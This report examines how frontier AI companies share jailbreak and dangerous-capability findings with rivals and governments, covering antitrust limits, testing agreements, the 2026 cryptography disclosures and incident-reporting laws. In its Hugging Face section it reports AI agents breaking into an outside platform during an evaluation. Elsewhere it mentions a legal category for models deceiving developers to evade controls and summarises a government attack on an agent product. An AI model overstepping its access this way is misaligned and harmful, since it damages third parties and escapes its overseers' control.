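US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and regulators may see an exchange of sensitive business information as a step towards such an agreement. Just Security reports that a researcher who finds a flaw affecting several companies' models may need a lawyer's approval before contacting a counterpart at another company. The wait for approval can be long enough to discourage busy researchers from asking.

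The companies have wanted clearer rules for some time. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's call for regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law permits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Under a 2014 statement, companies can still share warnings about cyberattacks, but FDD notes that the statement excludes information that might reveal business details or affect prices. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on possible new guidance, but they had issued none for AI security when the Just Security article was published.

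The bill of 23 July 2026 would protect companies that share information in good faith about six kinds of AI security risk, including weapons, distillation by hostile states and loss of human oversight. The Just Security article was written by contributors to the proposal, who have an interest in stressing how much antitrust law deters sharing. Their explanation is still plausible, because the Forum's own director told Congress much the same.

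Officials have been more suspicious. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted a strong AI industry without unlawful information-sharing. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration was calling their request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

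Both later criticisms were about exemptions that would let companies agree to limit or slow development. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, contributors were still debating whether such agreements need special protection. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is a much smaller step. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure that members' exchanges comply with antitrust law. If so, antitrust law gives a member little excuse for keeping a jailbreak to itself. It better explains why members have not planned a joint response to copying.

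Companies also worry that a useful warning may reveal trade secrets, such as how they built their models or protect them. The Forum says its arrangements safeguard intellectual property, and the list of permitted uses has the same purpose. But a company can't easily check what a rival's engineers do with a warning. Companies fear that sharing a warning will bring legal liability or a penalty from a regulator, so the Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting. It argues that companies will share less if each exchange could trigger a duty to report.

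Some information is also dangerous in itself, such as a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a pathogen. The Forum's approach is to exchange such material securely among a few companies. In March 2025, it proposed three levels of disclosure for the results of biological safety tests: publish them, share them only within trusted networks of experts, or keep them private.

### What the other ten signatories can use

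The ten signatories outside the Forum have no publicly known equivalent private channel. They can read the Forum's papers, comment on its jailbreak ratings and apply for membership if they meet the requirements. The planned pilot may not reach many of them, because the Forum intends to begin with other frontier developers. SpaceXAI, an obvious candidate for the pilot, is not among the sixteen companies that made the 2023 promise.

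Meserole also testified about existing cybersecurity bodies, including information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies in one industry warn one another about attacks. These bodies are well suited to reports of break-ins, but less obviously to reports of jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. The Trump administration proposed a centre specifically for AI in July 2025, but FDD reports that an official at the federal cybersecurity agency said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for setting it up. Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, which suits the Forum's members better than companies outside it, such as Cohere and Stability AI.

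Three Forum members are planning a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. For now, a signatory outside the Forum that discovers a jailbreak affecting several models can contact each developer directly, but has no assurance that they would do the same for it.

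## What companies have told governments since 2025

Wang and colleagues could credit only two of the sixteen signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, with sharing safety information with governments by the end of 2024. Google and Microsoft have since signed testing agreements with the same US body. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also told the US government about a dangerous capability months before the public heard of it. This is the clearest known case of companies doing what the 2023 promise describes.

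### The American testing agreements

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre stayed inside NIST and continued to test companies' models. Lutnick told it to focus on national security threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems as well.

MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated its August 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, dated 5 May 2026, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Since xAI never signed the 2023 commitments, the number of signatories with a known agreement rose from two to four.

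The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't measure a model's knowledge of weapons if safeguards block its answers. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break that number down by company.

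Google and Microsoft would now also earn the point for sharing information with governments, by the standard that Wang and colleagues applied to the 2024 memoranda. NIST says the new agreements support information-sharing but, as in 2024, mentions no duty to report known dangers.

*US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a New York Times report of 23 June that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta as the only major US developer still holding out. The title of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggests that an agreement was close at the time, but no signing has been publicly reported since. NIST's two announcements name neither Meta nor the other eleven signatories, including Amazon, a Forum member.

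### A flaw found and fixed

This kind of access has led to at least one well-documented fix. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer session the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

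OpenAI had an interest in showing that the arrangement worked, but its account is much more specific than anything the Forum has published about exchanges between companies. The episode is good evidence that testing agreements make products safer. But because the government warned OpenAI, rather than the reverse, it provides little evidence about whether companies volunteer what they know.

The British institute, which changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, did similar work. OpenAI said the institute examined the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had given British and American testers prototypes of its safeguards, and that one jailbreak they found led the company to restructure a safeguard instead of patching it.

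Google DeepMind signed a memorandum on joint safety research with the British institute in December 2025, and said the two had tested its models together since the institute was founded in 2023. If that testing was a standing arrangement, Google's score of zero for sharing information with governments in the 2025 study was too low.

### A less visible recipient

The American centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing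 AI models remains hidden*.

The administration also hired a director for the centre in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By October the centre had a new name that used President Trump's preferred term for AI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

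Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others expect the move to bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is small, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The changes make it harder for a company to know who will read a warning and what they will do with it. They also remove one of the few places where the public could see evidence that companies were sharing information.

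The voluntary accord of September 2026 may not fill the gap. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. As of an Associated Press report in November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their word.

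### The cryptography findings

Anthropic published its first cryptography findings of 2026 on 28 July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had developed with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication put nobody at risk.

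The companies handled later findings differently. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google held private talks with CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. In these talks, which began in the summer, the companies said they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

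On 2 December, three federal bodies said publicly that American companies "have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information in a separate notice the same day.

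Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had "promptly reported these weaknesses to the US government" and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exact discovery dates.

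This closely fits the sharing commitment, because the companies themselves took non-public information about a dangerous capability to the government. The government could then use it, and the NSA issued guidance urging organisations to move to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Outsiders still can't check whether the two companies acted "promptly", because the companies have withheld the dates that would show how long they waited. It is also unclear when the two companies told each other, or whether they told the other members of the Forum. The joint statement does not mention the 2023 commitments, and even a company that had never signed them would have had strong reasons to tell the NSA about a weakness in the internet's encryption.

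The request to pause shows that reporting can harm a company's interests. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their statement and defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, a company that reports a dangerous capability risks delaying its own product. That could discourage future reports, though a company already under such scrutiny has less chance of hiding the capability.

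### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. This called for a different kind of warning because the harm had already begun. Hugging Face needed to know to contain the intrusion, other developers because they run similar tests, and governments because the same thing might happen elsewhere.

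The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. This public admission came at least three and a half weeks after the event, so it was no substitute for an early private warning. It is unclear when OpenAI first told Hugging Face, which government bodies it told and when, and whether it alerted the other Forum members before the news was public. A dated list of those notifications would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. Without one, this case can't be used to judge whether OpenAI kept its sharing commitment.

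### Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting

The cryptography findings and the break-in fall on either side of a distinction that the Frontier Model Forum drew in its May 2026 brief.

| | Voluntary information sharing | Mandatory incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, before harm occurs | After an event that meets a legal definition |
| Direction | Between all parties | Usually from a company to an authority |
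| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight |
| Example | A briefing on a new capability | Notice of a serious security breach |

The Forum thinks companies should report near misses and minor incidents through voluntary channels. It warns that a broad legal definition would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that short deadlines would force companies to report before they understand what happened. These concerns are reasonable, but the Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report, and they would benefit from narrow definitions. Governments could also easily address the worry about deadlines by requiring a brief first notice and letting the company add its analysis later.

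The Frontier Model Forum handles only voluntary reporting. In slides for a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, it said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". In a brief two days earlier, it said it was still exploring sharing information with government partners, almost three years after its founders had promised a mechanism that would include governments.

### What the law now requires

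California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents. The table lists the laws' main terms as enacted, including New York's later amendments.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
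| What | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents and possible remedies |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Yearly reports from the office | No routine publication of incident reports |

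The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code replaces "undue delay" with specific deadlines. Companies that follow it have between two and fifteen days to file a first report, depending on the harm, and file fuller reports later. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The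 Hugging Face break-in, which involved no reported injuries, would probably be reportable only under this last category. The EU code's category of cybersecurity breaches fits the break-in better, but it is unclear whether the reporting duty covers unreleased models that a company is testing in the United States.

The cryptography findings fit none of the incident duties well, because nobody had used the weaknesses to cause harm. Other provisions fit better. California requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Companies that follow the EU code give the AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time they release the model. Neither is a substitute for telling the NSA about a weakness as soon as researchers find it.

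### Whether these laws end the promise

The signatories said they intended to keep their commitments until regulation covered "substantially the same issues". A company could argue that this has now happened. California and the EU require developers to publish or submit information about their safety practices, and both now have a government body that receives reports of serious incidents. The argument is somewhat persuasive for the sixth commitment, on public reporting.

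The case that laws have replaced the companies' promises is much weaker for the sharing commitment. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell another developer anything, and they only partly cover the other half of the promise, sharing with governments. Jailbreaks are one of the promise's three subjects, but California's law does not count a jailbreak that has hurt nobody as an incident, and New York's law will not apply until January 2027. The laws also cover only companies with very large models, and several of the sixteen signatories have none. The sharing commitment has therefore not expired by its own terms, and it remains the only promise all sixteen have made to warn other companies.
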